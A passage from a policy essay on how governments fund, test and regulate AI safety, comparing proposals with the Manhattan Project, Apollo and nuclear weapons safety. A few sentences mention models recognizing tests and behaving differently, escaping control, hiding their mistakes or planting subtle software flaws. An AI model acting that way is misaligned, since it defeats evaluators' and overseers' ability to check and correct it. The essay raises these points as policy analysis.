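These shares are too low in one respect, because the National Science Foundation also pays for research on making AI trustworthy. They are too high in another, because some of CAISI's work is about competition with China or political values. The last column includes quantum research unrelated to AI, and the table leaves out military and intelligence spending, much of which is secret.

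Company spending is far larger than any of these sums. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). At that rate, the four companies would spend the equivalent of CAISI's entire 2026 allowance about every seven minutes. Not all of that spending is for AI, and some of it pays for security and reliability. But companies don't publish their safety spending in a form comparable with the government's, so nobody can calculate what share of its spending the industry devotes to safety.

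### Designs for a state-led project

Some people want governments to do much more than test models and fund research. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI at least as good as humans at every mental task. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It would also give their orders the highest defense priority, so suppliers would have to fill them first.

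The recommendation included no safety budget and gave no one the authority to stop the work. Critics, including the journalist Garrison Lovely, objected that the commission had offered little evidence of a comparable Chinese project. American officials had earlier overestimated German work on an atomic bomb and the number of Soviet missiles.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended that the US government take charge of AGI development. He expected this to happen by 2027 or 2028, because private companies could not protect their models from foreign spies. The companies might remain contractors, or merge their research teams under government direction. He argued that a lead of a year or two over China would give the project time to solve safety problems, while a lead of two months would not. The argument is reasonable if the leader uses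 the time for safety. After Germany's defeat, the United States had no close rival but kept building bombs, and its laboratory safety was still poor enough that two scientists died.

An article in Lawfare proposed Apollo as a better model. NASA was a civilian agency that worked in public, with money from Congress and equipment from private contractors. Auditors and journalists could examine an AI project like that much more easily than a secret one. It might also have Apollo's strongest reason to spend on safety, which was that a crew's death would have meant failure on live television. But it would need a goal that included safety as clearly as Apollo's goal of returning the crew safely to Earth, and nobody has agreed on one.

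Allied governments and companies could also form a partnership. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group, suggested in 2025 drawing lessons from Intelsat, the satellite organization that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. A private company, Comsat, represented the United States and at first held most of the votes. For AI, the partners would probably include countries that make advanced chips or the machines for producing them, which would give those countries bargaining power. Each government would have its own reasons to check the work, but each would also be another possible source of leaks.

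### The case against one project

Supporters of a single project argue that it would end the race between American companies and make their models easier to protect. But it could intensify the race with other countries. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that China would not stay passive during a Manhattan Project for AI. Data centers on that scale are easy to see from space, and China might sabotage them before the United States gained a permanent advantage.

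Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the main reason to race is the belief that the winner would gain overwhelming power. If that belief is true, a rival has good reason to go to war to prevent that outcome, and the winner may not be able to control what it has built. The argument is weaker if AI gives its owners a large but ordinary advantage, but then there is also less reason for an emergency program.

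Centralizing AI development also creates a danger at home. Hadshar and Tom Davidson concluded in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that centralization would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power in a few hands. When several companies are developing AI, they can check each other's claims, and a dissatisfied researcher can leave for a competitor. In a single secret project, a safety researcher who was overruled might have nowhere else to raise the concern.

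These objections apply less to a project that only does safety research or builds tools to defend against misuse. It would have less to hide from rivals, who could benefit from its results. The United States similarly hoped the Soviet Union would copy the idea of putting coded locks on weapons.

### A budget that safety controls

CAISI has its own line in the budget request, but it is a small office in an agency whose total budget the president wants to cut by 54 percent. Much of that cut comes from ending one-time projects. Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would authorize funding through 2032, longer than most safety offices in the historical cases could count on, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

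Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" and admitted that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many technical experts it could hire. Changes to both the funding and the hiring limit may come up again before the full House votes. The committee also gave the center more work, including assessing AI systems that do AI research on their own (House Science Committee). *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation, had asked appropriators to increase the center's funding. The coalition's members ranged from advocacy groups to the software company Workday.

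Setting aside a fixed share of the research budget for safety would avoid guessing a sum. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues urged governments and companies to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. A third of the $728.2 million in the 2027 request would be about $243 million, nine times the request for CAISI.

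Officials could fill much of that by relabeling existing projects. The largest Genesis project will spend $60 million on using AI to deliver nuclear plants "faster and safer." This isn't research on the safety of AI, though it may well make reactors safer. A manager who listed it under safety would report safety spending of more than twice CAISI's requested budget without funding any new work. The nanotechnology program's managers made nearly the same mistake when they counted water filters as research on the risks of nanomaterials.

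Voluntary set-asides are easy to abandon. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team studying how to control AI much smarter than people. The company disbanded the team less than a year later. Fortune reported that the team never received its share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI's promise had no legal force, unlike the genome program's 5 percent.

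Computing time might be a good unit for a safety set-aside. The Energy Department already allocates time on its supercomputers and could reserve a fixed share for safety research. Auditors could check the hours exactly, although they would still have to judge what the research was for.

### Power to stop a release

Three congressional proposals would give the government clearer power to block dangerous models. Transformer, an AI news publication, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none is law.

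| Proposal | Main sponsor | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Approval required before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | One Republican backer so far | Government evaluators inside companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The Commerce Department's withdrawal order to Anthropic shows that the government can already stop a model. But the government used an export law, so companies could not know in advance what evidence of safety would satisfy it. A licensing system with published standards would be fairer to companies and easier for courts to review, but it would take longer to set up. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months.

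The regulator's place in government also matters. The Commerce Department promotes American exports, including AI, so its secretary would have a reason to approve a model that was falling behind a foreign competitor. Congress could create a separate commission instead, but since the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling, a president can probably fire its members at will. Neither regulator would be as secure as Rickover was for three decades.

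Approval before release also comes late, because a company may use a new model in its own research for months before offering it to the public. A model that could escape control or help someone steal it would already be dangerous during those months. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators could see problems earlier. They would resemble the representatives Rickover stationed at shipyards, as long as they reported to the regulator and had enough technical knowledge to question what company staff told them.

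### Requirements that officials can measure

Nuclear weapon designers had a numerical target for one-point safety, but AI has no agreed equivalent. People disagree about which events to prevent, and testing can't easily show that any of them is rare enough.

Suppose a regulator wants 95 percent confidence that a model gives dangerous help in fewer than one in a million conversations. If the model passes every test, the number of tests, *n*, must satisfy:

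**(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 3 million**

A company could run three million automated tests, but the result would mean little unless the tests resembled real use. A person who wants dangerous help keeps trying until something works, rather than asking at random. Some models can also recognize that they are in a test and may behave differently. Even a model that met the limit could give dangerous help 1,000 times a day if it had a billion conversations daily.

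Designers of nuclear weapons dealt with a similar problem by assuming that the explosive had already detonated at the most dangerous point. A regulator could likewise assume that a skilled attacker had found the worst possible request. But a detonation can start at only a limited number of places in a warhead, while a model can receive a practically unlimited number of requests. Sandia could also multiply the failure rates of two independent safety switches, but nobody can yet divide a large model into parts whose failures are known to be independent.

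Governments can measure other things in the meantime. Under the EU's law, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold is easy to check, but it measures the size of the effort rather than the danger. Detrick's practice of counting infections may be more useful to copy. In June 2026, the House committee approved a bill that would require NIST to set up a voluntary program to track flaws in AI systems. Companies would report more if, like Detrick's workers, they were not punished for it, although a no-punishment policy would be hard to defend after a serious accident.

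### Outside scrutiny

Congress has examined AI budgets in public, and appropriators' questions about Genesis resemble those NASA's auditors asked. Other outside checks have weakened. In April 2026, Trump dismissed all 22 sitting members of the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation and approves its major awards. Every seat was still vacant in July. The foundation is requesting far more money for AI than NIST is.

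The testing of new models is even less visible. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for early access. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could teach others to do the same. But outsiders can't tell whether the tests affect anything unless the government at least discloses which models it tested and whether it asked for changes. The NRC publishes much more about reactors, which also raise security concerns.

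Finding faults in commercial AI models depends less on official openness, because researchers anywhere can test a model once it is on sale, and they often find faults that the company missed. Before the *Challenger* accident, only NASA and its contractors were in a position to test the Shuttle's O-rings. However, outside testing of AI models begins only after release and doesn't cover models that a company or government keeps for its own use.

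### Purchasing rules

Governments can also set conditions on the AI they buy. In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to test AI and assess its effects before using it for decisions with serious consequences, such as those affecting people's rights or safety. Senior officials can waive these requirements, and waivers undermined the Orange Book's higher security grades.

AI products change even faster than computers did. One military network system took five years to evaluate, and many generations of AI models would be replaced in that time. A workable rule would have to rely on tests that take days or weeks, and require them again whenever the company made a large change.

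The government's bargaining power is probably weaker as well. In the early years of computing, the military was often the largest customer. Today's AI companies sell mostly to businesses and the public, so a company could ignore an expensive federal requirement and lose only a small part of its income. Besides money, the Genesis Mission offers its 24 partner organizations, mostly companies, a connection to national laboratories and their scientific data. The Energy Department could make that access depend on evidence of safety.

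### How AI differs from the earlier technologies

The Manhattan Project's contractors needed the government's money, uranium and permission. AI companies have their own money, and their staff usually understand the newest models better than officials do. When AI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, the companies had to tell the government. CAISI's request includes up to 34 new positions for testing and related work. These would help, but CAISI will still need the companies' cooperation.

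AI safety is also unusually hard to separate from capability. Engineers could point to the shielding at Hanford, even if they disagreed about how much of its cost to count. In AI, the same research often serves both purposes. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers, partly to make AI follow human wishes. It then helped turn text predictors into popular products. In OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022), people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a standard model more than 100 times its size. An accountant could reasonably count the training as safety, capability or both.

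AI failures may be harder to notice than explosions. A model could put a subtle flaw into software, or give slightly biased advice to millions of people, without anyone tracing the harm back to it. In this respect, AI failures resemble security breaches in the shared computers of the 1970s.

Some failures are also impossible to undo. A company can't recall a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, once it has published them or a spy has stolen them. But if the model runs only on the company's own computers, the company can correct or withdraw every copy within hours. After Sandia's warning, the government took ten years to begin modifying its unsafe bombs. For models that stay under their developer's control, delays will more often come from reluctance to act than from the repair itself.

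### The sponsor's own interest in safe AI

A hopeful reply to all this is that an unreliable AI also fails its sponsor. An army doesn't want a drone that attacks its own troops, and the Energy Department doesn't want a reactor design with invented test results. If this reply is right, governments and companies will pay for much of AI safety without a special budget, as NASA paid for backup systems on Apollo. The popularity of models trained on human feedback supports this view.

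The reply works best for faults that the sponsor notices and suffers from. A model that refuses orders or makes obvious mistakes will lose customers, but one that completes its task while helping a stranger make a weapon may not, and one that hides its mistakes well will not. Detrick's managers had strong reasons to protect their laboratory workers, but those reasons did not protect the people of San Francisco. Sponsors of AI may likewise spend too little on protection when the harm would fall on the public, other countries, or people many years from now.

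A sponsor may also learn too late that its interests were at stake. NASA never wanted to lose a Shuttle, but its managers badly underestimated the risk. An AI developer that wants a safe product can make the same mistake, and if each model has a new dangerous capability, the developer will have less operating experience to correct it.
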